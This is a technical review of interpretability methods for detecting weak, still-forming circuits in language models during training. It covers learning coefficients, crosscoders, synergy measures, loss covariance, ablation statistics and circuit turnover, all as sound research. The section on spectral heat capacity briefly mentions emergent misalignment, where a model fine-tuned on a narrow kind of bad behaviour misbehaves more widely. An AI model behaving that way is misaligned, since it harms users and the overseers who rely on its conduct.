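A change in the LLC doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit is growing. The LLC fell during LM3 while previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer of about 50,000 parameters to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Its LLC fell considerably over two long stages, in which many weights collapsed to zero and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. They present the LLC as a way to detect change before the mechanism is understood, and acknowledge that someone must then interpret the change. They expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus.

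### One head and one kind of text at a time

The LLC is more informative when researchers apply it to parts of the model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) vary the weights of one head while holding all other weights fixed. They can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code.

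The researchers applied this to the same two-layer, 16-head model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified by other means, including previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common phrases. Among the phrase heads, the number of phrases memorised accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in the final coefficient. The grouping used curves from the whole training run, though, so it doesn't show that the types could be told apart early in training.

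Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary training data, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Ablation confirmed that this head contributed more to the model's performance on repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

The method also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described. A multigram is a common sequence of usually three or four tokens, which need not be adjacent. To find how much each head contributed to simple multigrams, the kind a one-layer transformer can learn, they measured the loss against the predictions of such a transformer. From LM3 onwards, the first-layer multigram heads lost much of their information about simple multigrams, although ablation showed that they still helped to predict multigrams. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had begun to supply information to the second layer.

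Wang and colleagues tested this on a second-layer head that helps to close brackets. They corrupted only the information that reached it from the first-layer multigram heads, leaving those heads' other effects intact. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the time they had predicted, but had little effect on simple brackets by the end of training. The coefficient had helped them decide where to look, but they needed patching, ablation and a reading of example texts to work out what the circuit did.

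The main drawbacks are that the estimate is imprecise and takes a lot of compute. Its theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than their exact values. They took 800 samples per estimate, each using about as much compute as a training step. At that rate, following all 16 heads through 100 checkpoints would take as much compute as about 1.3 million training steps, compared with 50,000 to train the model.

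Ablating each head and measuring the loss on ordinary text takes much less compute and also needs no task. In the same model, the loss curves distinguished the previous-token heads and one of the two induction heads. They were less clear for the other induction head, but better at showing that one phrase head had begun by attending to spaces. Anyone proposing a signal that takes more compute should therefore show what it adds to plain ablation.

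### Features that persist across checkpoints

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers track features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. Sparse dictionary methods find features by learning to rebuild each activation from a few directions. If a researcher trained a separate dictionary for each of two checkpoints, they would have to work out which features in one matched those in the other.

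A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for many checkpoints at once. Given the same text, it combines the activations a^θ(x) from every checkpoint θ into a single list of feature strengths f(x). It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own directions:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}$$

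The function σ sets most feature strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction at one checkpoint, and training penalises the length of that column whenever the feature is active. If a feature does not exist at some checkpoint, its column there shrinks towards zero. The column's length, called the decoder norm, therefore measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features were present in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, some abruptly and some gradually. Features that another language model judged more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of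 100.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 21 to 210 billion tokens. L4.H4 in Pythia 1B had become an induction head much earlier, by 6.3 billion tokens. The models differ in size, but one measurement also tracks a head while the other tracks features. An induction head can work on any pair of tokens, while the features that use its output may respond to particular words or contexts and keep forming long after the head has formed.

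Most features also changed direction sharply at around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. This is a reason to be cautious about patching between early and late checkpoints. A detector trained to recognise a feature's direction in the finished model would also probably miss the feature before then.

Ge and colleagues estimated each feature's effect on Pythia 160M's performance at subject–verb agreement, induction and indirect object identification. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, came later and took turns as the largest contributor. These features are more specific than a change in the PR or the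 LLC, because a researcher can read the texts that activate a feature and name it. But a list of features does not show how the model computes one from another.

The penalty that makes the decoder norm useful may also hide weak features. Suppose a feature's true strength at an early checkpoint is s, its decoder norm is d, and the crosscoder minimises (s − d)² + λd, where λ is now the size of the penalty. The best value of d is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. A feature could therefore grow for some time while its decoder norm stays at zero. The exact cutoff depends on the form of the penalty, but any penalty that pushes absent features to zero is likely to do the same to some weak ones.

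Ge and colleagues also included the late checkpoints when they built the dictionary, and ranked features by their average effect across all 32 checkpoints. A developer halfway through training would have only the early checkpoints, and a crosscoder trained on those might not include a faint feature in its dictionary. The computation and memory required also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

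### Synergy between neurons

Information theory offers a way to detect neurons that work together without specifying what they compute. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, use a quantity called O-information. For n variables it is

$$\Omega = (n-2)H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\big]$$

where H is entropy, Z is the whole set and Z₋ⱼ is the set without variable j. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, with the variables repeating the same information. A negative value means that synergy dominates, with the group carrying information that its members lack individually.

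If three bits are copies of one random bit, each bit, each pair and all three together have an entropy of 1 bit. The formula gives 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1, which is pure redundancy. If instead two bits are random and independent, and the third is 1 only when they differ, each bit still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each pair and all three together have an entropy of 2 bits. The formula then gives 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. Any two of these bits determine the third, but knowing only one doesn't help predict either of the others.

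Clauw and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 97. They sorted the 250 hidden neurons into 10 clusters, then searched combinations of clusters for the most synergistic and the most redundant. With weak weight decay, redundancy was high at first. Synergy then rose, fell and rose again, before declining as test accuracy improved. Networks that grokked had a small peak in synergy early in training, while networks that never grokked had less synergy or lost it quickly.

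The early peak is suggestive, but the networks that failed to grok had different training settings, such as a weight decay of 10 or 50 instead of 0.1 or 2. Those settings could have lowered synergy directly. Clauw and colleagues say that they need more models and statistical tests to confirm the prediction. They also trained the synergistic neurons alone to test whether they were responsible for generalisation, but in some networks the remaining neurons did almost as well.

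The entropy estimate is also limited because it approximates the clusters' joint behaviour from pairwise correlations. It would detect no synergy in the second example above, where every pair is uncorrelated. Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that O-information is hard to scale to larger networks, and clustering the neurons first may obscure some of the structure they hope to find.

### Losses that move together

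The signal that takes the least compute to measure during training uses only the model's losses. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) reason in *early warning signals for capabilities during training* that a new ability affects many examples at once. The losses on those examples should therefore start to fluctuate together as training begins to move towards that ability, possibly before the average loss improves.

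The researcher chooses a probe set of examples and records the loss on each at regular intervals. The researcher then computes the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window of training steps to measure how strongly each pair moves together. The signal, called the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues.

With four examples whose losses fluctuate independently with a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are all 1 and the heat capacity is zero. If the four losses are instead perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the heat capacity is 3. When every pair has correlation r, the heat capacity is 3r², so weak coordination produces a very weak signal. For example, a correlation of 0.2 gives a heat capacity of only 0.12.

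Other changes can raise the heat capacity. If the losses stay independent but one has a variance of 4, the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the heat capacity is about 1.7. A steady fall in all the losses would also make them appear to move together unless the researcher removes the trend. A useful alarm would have to exclude such causes.

Hennick and Corlouer report that the signal worked with almost no tuning on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely. Nearly all of their tests used transitions they could already reproduce and locate. These are sensible first tests, but they give little evidence of how often the signal would rise when no new ability followed.

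Their theory also suggests that early warning is possible for only some transitions. In some, the loss landscape gradually flattens around the model's current position. This weakens the pull back towards that position, so random fluctuations grow and take longer to die away. In others, the model jumps to a separate solution while its current one remains stable, and there may be no change beforehand. Hennick and Corlouer think the best one can do then is detect the first small piece of the new structure as it forms. If a circuit assembled suddenly, there would likewise be little or no warning. A commenter on their post asked whether the signal would also rise when a model learns a skill gradually. If so, it would be less specific to sudden transitions but more useful for finding weak circuits.

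The main practical difficulty is choosing the probe set. If none of the examples depends on an ability, their losses cannot reveal it. Hennick and Corlouer expect a small random sample to be enough for simple datasets but not for large models, where researchers have to decide which abilities to look for.

### Choosing between the signals

The signals differ greatly in cost, and the cheaper ones generally give less information about what is changing.

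| Signal | Main cost | What the researcher supplies | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | One batch of text per checkpoint | Suitable prompts and a position to read | Heads with varied outputs |
| Gap in weight updates | Storing recent updates | Nothing beyond the weights | Concentration of training on a few directions |
| LLC | Hundreds of training steps per checkpoint | Ordinary text | A change somewhere in the model |
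| Refined LLC | Hundreds of training steps per head per checkpoint | Ordinary or selected text | Heads that are changing, and the text they matter for |
| Crosscoder | Training a large dictionary on many checkpoints | Ordinary text, then names for the features | Individual features |
| O-information | Searching combinations of neurons | Ordinary inputs | Groups of neurons that act jointly |
| Spectral heat capacity | Repeated loss measurements on a probe set | Examples that depend on the ability | Examples whose losses move together |

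None of these methods needs labelled answers to compute its signal, but most need some knowledge of the ability to tie the signal to it. Researchers supply that knowledge when they choose the prompts or the probe set, or when they name features afterwards. The gap in weight updates and the ordinary LLC require the least prior knowledge, but they also reveal the least about which computation is forming.

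A rise in any of these measures also doesn't show that the components involved affect a behaviour, so a researcher would still have to ablate or patch them. The refined LLC comes closest to showing this because it measures how much changing a head's weights raises the loss, but it combines the effects of everything the head does.

The signals are therefore most useful for deciding where to investigate further. A developer could measure spectral heat capacity during training and save extra checkpoints whenever it rose, then use the participation ratio or simple ablations to choose heads for closer study. In Pythia 1B, extra checkpoints between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens would show much more precisely when L4.H4 became an induction head and how much warning its participation ratio gave.

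## Telling a growing circuit from noise

Suppose one of the signals above picks out three attention heads at an early checkpoint, and ablating them lowers the right answer's logit by 0.05. The heads could be the beginning of a circuit, but the drop could also come from sampling error, from damage that removing almost any three heads would do, or from losing something the heads do for every task. Researchers have checks for each possibility, but they have run them almost entirely on finished models. Effects are large in those models, and circuits still often fail at least one check.

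### How many prompts a small effect needs

The usual design is a paired test. The researcher runs every prompt twice, with and without the ablation, and records the difference, which cancels out whatever makes some prompts easier than others. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ across n prompts, their average has a standard error of σ/√n. At the conventional 5 per cent significance level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would pass only half the time. To pass 80 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest effect the test can reliably detect is therefore

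$$\delta \approx \frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used 70 prompts for indirect object identification. If the standard deviation is 1, that would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.33, but detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 3,100 prompts.

Showing that a circuit is growing can take more data than showing that it has an effect. If a researcher draws new prompts at each checkpoint, both measurements contribute error, and detecting a rise of 0.05 takes about 6,300 prompts per checkpoint. Reusing the same prompts reduces this number if prompts with large effects at one checkpoint also tend to have large effects at the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between the effects at the two checkpoints, the number falls back to about 3,100.

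These figures assume that the researcher chose the heads in advance. Pythia 1B has 128 heads. If none of them had any effect and a researcher tested each on 70 prompts, the strongest would still appear to have an effect of about 0.3. Testing all 128 at ten checkpoints would produce around 64 "significant" results by chance, and correcting for that many tests roughly triples the number of prompts needed. A remedy that needs fewer prompts is to choose the components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it.

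Templates can also make a sample look larger than it is, because prompts from the same template tend to give similar results. Suppose 3,100 prompts come from 15 templates, and 5 per cent of the variance in their effects lies between templates. They then carry about as much information as 275 independent prompts, enough to detect an effect of 0.17. Adding templates would help much more than filling the existing ones with more names.

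### Random ablations

A precisely measured effect may still mean little, since removing any part of a network tends to do some damage. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore compares each candidate circuit with a random set of other heads, with the same number in each layer because some layers are more sensitive than others. Xu also ablates every head in those layers to see how much damage is possible.

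One of Xu's models, with 51 million parameters, had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while ablating four other heads in the same layer left accuracy unchanged.

Comparing a group of heads with random heads does not always give a clear result. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much models benefit from seeing a block of random tokens twice, then ablates large groups of heads associated with that ability. In GPT-Neo, an open language model, ablating random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1 per cent of the benefit, so the test could hardly distinguish any group from random heads. In Pythia 2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, leaving too few others in the same layers for a separate control. Ablating the group destroyed 97.1 per cent of the benefit, while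 ablating random sets of the same size from the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9 per cent, but those sets did not come from the same mix of layers.

A single random set is also a weak comparison. A candidate that does more damage than all of B random sets has a p-value of 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. Twenty sets are just enough to get below 5 per cent. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) uses ten, which cannot get below 9 per cent by ranking alone, and reports their mean and standard deviation instead. It also notes that random sets vary a lot in the first two layers, so a researcher working there would need more of them.

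### Null distributions

Attention scores also need to be compared with chance. Xu calculated chance scores for induction selectivity by replacing the induction target with random positions, using 500 draws at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints.

| Training step | 99th percentile of chance scores | Highest chance score | Highest real score | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.3 | 125.5 | 20 |
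| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256.2 | 177.6 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74.2 | 192.4 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 767.5 | 152.0 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482.3 | 181.6 | 33 |

The 99th percentile of the chance scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, so a threshold of a little over 2 would work at every checkpoint tested. The maximum ranged from 7 to 767 and is useless as a threshold, because it would have rejected every real head at three of the five checkpoints. It can be this high because some heads put nearly all their attention on one position, and a random draw occasionally lands on it.

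Xu's calibration begins at about 2 billion tokens, which is late for a weak circuit. Using it to detect L4.H4 at 1.07 billion tokens assumes that chance scores were similar then.

A head can beat chance on attention without being part of the causal circuit. In the finished model, 33 heads scored above the 99th percentile, but Xu puts the full causal circuit at six heads. That count is imprecise because the intact model completed only about 81 of the 2,000 test sequences correctly (about 4 per cent), and the estimate of each head's contribution depends on those successes.

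A broader control is to run the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning it, and standard software reported that parts of its brain responded to the people's emotions. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a simple classifier trained on them did better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations, but other false findings survive that correction, and only a comparison with a randomised network can detect them.

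Suitable controls for a growing circuit include the untrained model, a copy with one block's weights randomised, and an earlier checkpoint. If the pruning account is right, the untrained model already contains some of the circuit, so comparing against it measures what training has added.

### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

Components can score higher than random sets because the model needs them for every task. Ablating them and measuring other tasks as well checks for this directly. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) subtracts the largest damage to any other task from the damage to the target task. It tested the top five heads in each of 18 combinations of model and task. Thirteen of these sets were cleanly selective, two were selective but ablating them did wider damage, and three failed.

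Even an ablation result that looks clean can include large side effects. On questions about dates, ablating five heads in a Llama model lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.21, which cuts its typical probability by about 70 per cent. The same ablation roughly halved the probability of the right answer on another task. The paper also ranks heads by this drop in log-probability, so the measured drop will tend to be too large unless the final test uses fresh prompts.

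Li and Subramani made a larger comparison, covering six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. They found a separate circuit C_i for each prompt, usually the top 10 per cent of components, and defined the task's circuit S as the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

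$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 16 of them are in S, that prompt scores 0.8.

For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta(A,A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta(A,B)$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 40 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 38 points on average, the gap is only 2 points. In that case the addition circuit matters a great deal to addition, but hardly more than the other circuits do.

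Li and Subramani calculated both measures with two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
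| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were usually consistent but not specific, while neuron circuits were usually specific but not consistent. In the addition task, however, ablating the components that belonged to no other task's circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent on the other tasks. The neuron circuit for indirect object identification failed this test, since ablating it left accuracy unchanged.

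Much of the overlap between circuits for different tasks consists of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. The measured effect of one of these circuits could rise during training because components used across tasks developed, even if nothing specific to its task grew. Subtracting the effect of the same ablation on unrelated tasks at every checkpoint would help separate task-specific growth from this general development.

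### Whether another search would find it

In Li and Subramani's comparison, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured similarity by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If the circuits in each pair are equal in size, the first pair shared about 37 per cent of their components and the second pair about 72 per cent.

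The circuit found also depends on the choice of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed) and ran the circuit search on every one. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The overlap was higher when the prompts were freshly generated (about 0.79) or paraphrased (about 0.80).

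Part of this instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With plain EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Changing the settings could also produce an almost entirely different circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit found by one version of EAP-IG for the Greater-Than task had an overlap of only 0.086 with a typical circuit for that task.

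They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is demanding for small circuits, since two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71, and would fail. Many of the circuits they compared in the Llama model also described it poorly. In two of the three tasks, the circuits' top prediction differed from the full model's on about 70 per cent of prompts or more, so it is not very surprising that the circuits disagreed with each other. For small circuits, it may be more useful to report how often each component appears across the bootstrap samples, since a few components could be stable while the rest change.

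### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some disagreement would remain even with better data, because a network can contain several circuits that each account for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each of these could be interpreted as more than 500 different arrangements of logic gates.

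Some of those circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for small size as well as faithfulness. The problem also occurs outside XOR. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

It is unclear how this carries over to language models. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on several logic gates at once reduced it. Language models are much larger than these networks and also learn far more tasks.

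A researcher tracking a weak circuit risks mistaking one of several circuits sufficient for a behaviour for the only one. If another circuit is growing faster, the tracked circuit's growth might be a poor guide to the behaviour. A researcher who finds several candidates can report which components they all share and also ablate the candidates together.

### Changing the ablation method

Researchers can also get different scores for the same circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single edges, whether they replaced activations with an average or with values from another prompt, and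 whether they did so at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero.

The result also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138 per cent. The second method is especially risky at early checkpoints, because the model's difference is close to zero on many prompts.

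There is often no single correct way to ablate an edge, because the choice of ablation helps define the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built to carry out a known program. One of its edges carries only information about each token's position. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge seems essential. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary.

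The choice of ablation method could make a circuit appear to grow when it isn't growing. If a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and training makes that vector longer, zero ablation would hurt performance more at each checkpoint, even though the head carries no information about the task. Mean ablation would show no effect at any checkpoint, because it replaces the head's output with its average, which is that same vector. Researchers should therefore use the same method at every checkpoint, then check that the effect also grows under a second method.

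### Large weights that do nothing useful

A young circuit's weights can grow before any effect on the output is measurable, but an Anthropic study gives a reason to distrust looking for the circuit directly in the weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer and calculated its virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one interpretable unit on another. For example, one virtual weight is the amount that the current token adds to the logit of a particular next token.

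The model has 4,096 tokens, so there are nearly 17 million of these token-to-token weights. All of them pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so training can't set each one independently. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the logit of "B" depends on how far the stream points in one direction, and the logit of "C" on how far it points in a direction 60 degrees away. To make "A" predict "B", training makes the model add a vector in B's direction whenever it reads "A". Because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, this also raises the logit of "C" by half as much. Doubling the vector doubles both increases. The weight from "A" to "C" would therefore grow steadily as training strengthens the prediction of "B", even if "C" never follows "A" in the training data.

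Turner and colleagues found a real case. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. They call such weights interference if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and use two measurements to find them. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a researcher removes the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. Effectiveness estimates how far the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

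$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

The vector a lists what the weight adds to each logit on text x, and the variance is taken over the model's output probabilities p. If the weight adds c to the logit of only one token, which has probability q, the variance is c²q(1 − q) and the effectiveness is half of that. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 therefore has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 400 times as much from half the logit change.

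The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Large weights were sometimes informative. For example, a unit that responded to Chinese text had its largest weights on the beginnings of Chinese characters.

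A weight's size is poor evidence that a circuit is forming. Its effectiveness is better evidence, but filtering by effectiveness at an early checkpoint could discard precursors, which have little effect until the rest of the circuit forms. Turner and colleagues studied only the final checkpoint of one very small model, so nobody yet knows how often ineffective weights later become useful.

### Better units

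In Li and Subramani's results, heads and blocks were too general, while neurons varied from prompt to prompt. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a type of sparse dictionary, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in the one model tested.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about neurons. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), examined the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Another model used these to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. Predicting a neuron's activity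 token by token was harder, but the predictions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

These findings are compatible with those of Li and Subramani, because a neuron can have a clear role and still take part in only a few of a task's prompts. If so, a researcher could track groups of neurons with similar descriptions instead of a fixed list. But the descriptions are most accurate for strong activations, and the relevant activations in a weak circuit may be faint. Tigges and colleagues also studied a finished model rather than one still in training.

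OpenAI researchers have trained models whose circuits are easier to isolate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while ablating the circuit itself severely damaged performance.

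Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to make a new prediction. The circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so they expected longer lists to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make those mistakes. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a high faithfulness score, because they had not used long lists to find it.

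Sparse models are very inefficient to train, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Their circuits can also be unfaithful explanations of the model, according to Drori's replication, which Turner and colleagues cite. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so a connection outside that group starts again from zero each time and cannot build up slowly. Sparse models might therefore lack the long weak stage that makes early detection possible in ordinary models.

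### A checklist for a weak circuit

A claim that a weak circuit is growing should pass the checks below at more than one checkpoint. The last column gives results from finished models, and weak circuits will probably do worse.

| Check | Reasonable standard | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data | At least (2.8σ/δ)² prompts for an effect of size δ, separate from those used to choose the components | 70 prompts detect an effect of 0.33 when σ is 1 |
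| More damage than chance | Larger effect than at least 20 random sets matched by layer | Li and Subramani's head-and-block circuits clearly beat one matched set on five of six tasks |
| Specific to the task | Much less damage to unrelated tasks | 13 of 18 groups of heads were cleanly selective; head-and-block circuits from EAP-IG had a gap of 0.7 points |
| Stable across prompts | Average overlap above 0.8, or a core of components that nearly always appears | Average overlap of 0.56 |
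| Found by another method | Overlap well above that between unrelated tasks | 0.23 for the same task, against 0.56 for different tasks |
| Robust to the ablation | The same rise under a second ablation method | One circuit's faithfulness ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent |

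## Following a circuit whose parts change

The working definition of a weak but growing circuit applies to one fixed set of components, but in language models a circuit's components often change during training. One head may stop contributing to a task while another takes its place, and the model's answers stay the same. Researchers call this turnover. Someone who tracked only the first head would see the circuit weaken, and tracking only the second would show a circuit growing for an ability the model already has.

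Whether the circuit is still the same depends on what has to persist. The strictest requirement is that it consists of the same heads, MLP blocks or neurons. Researchers can check this by listing the circuit's components at two checkpoints and calculating the Jaccard overlap of the lists. A looser requirement is that the algorithm persists, with the same steps feeding into each other in the same way, whichever heads carry them out. Testing this requires intervening on the connections between groups of heads. The loosest requirement is that the function persists, so that something in the model still produces the right output. Behavioural tests can establish this, but they don't show how the model produces that output. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks share a function, but researchers disagree about whether they share an algorithm.

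### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues made the first long study of this kind. Their clearest example is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna passed the salt to", the finished Pythia-160m model arrives at "Tom" in three steps:

1. Induction heads respond to the fact that "Anna" has appeared before. In larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its earlier copy, also contribute.
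2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Anna) bring this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "Anna".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Tom" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

The heads in these roles changed during training. L4.H6 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. A similar change occurred in the Greater-Than task, which relies on successor heads. These heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head, L5.H9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11.H0 gained more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

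To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching. They altered the output of one group of heads, let the change reach the model's answer only through the next group in the circuit, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They then divided this by the fall they got from altering everything that could influence the second group:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of the chosen heads through the next group}}{\text{effect of all earlier components through the next group}}$$

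If altering the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2 through the name-mover heads, and altering every earlier component lowers it by 2, the S-inhibition heads' share is 60 per cent.

The shares for all three steps stayed stable once the circuit had formed, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The same was true in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The shares could stay stable while heads joined and left the circuit because Tigges and colleagues chose the heads again at each checkpoint. They included a head if it scored above 10 per cent on the test for its role and ablating it lowered the logit difference.

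This is good evidence that the known algorithm persisted, but with a share of 50 per cent, half of a step's effect still comes from other components. A second route to the answer could have developed among them. The measurements also began only after every type of head had appeared, so they don't show whether the algorithm was the same while the circuit was weak.

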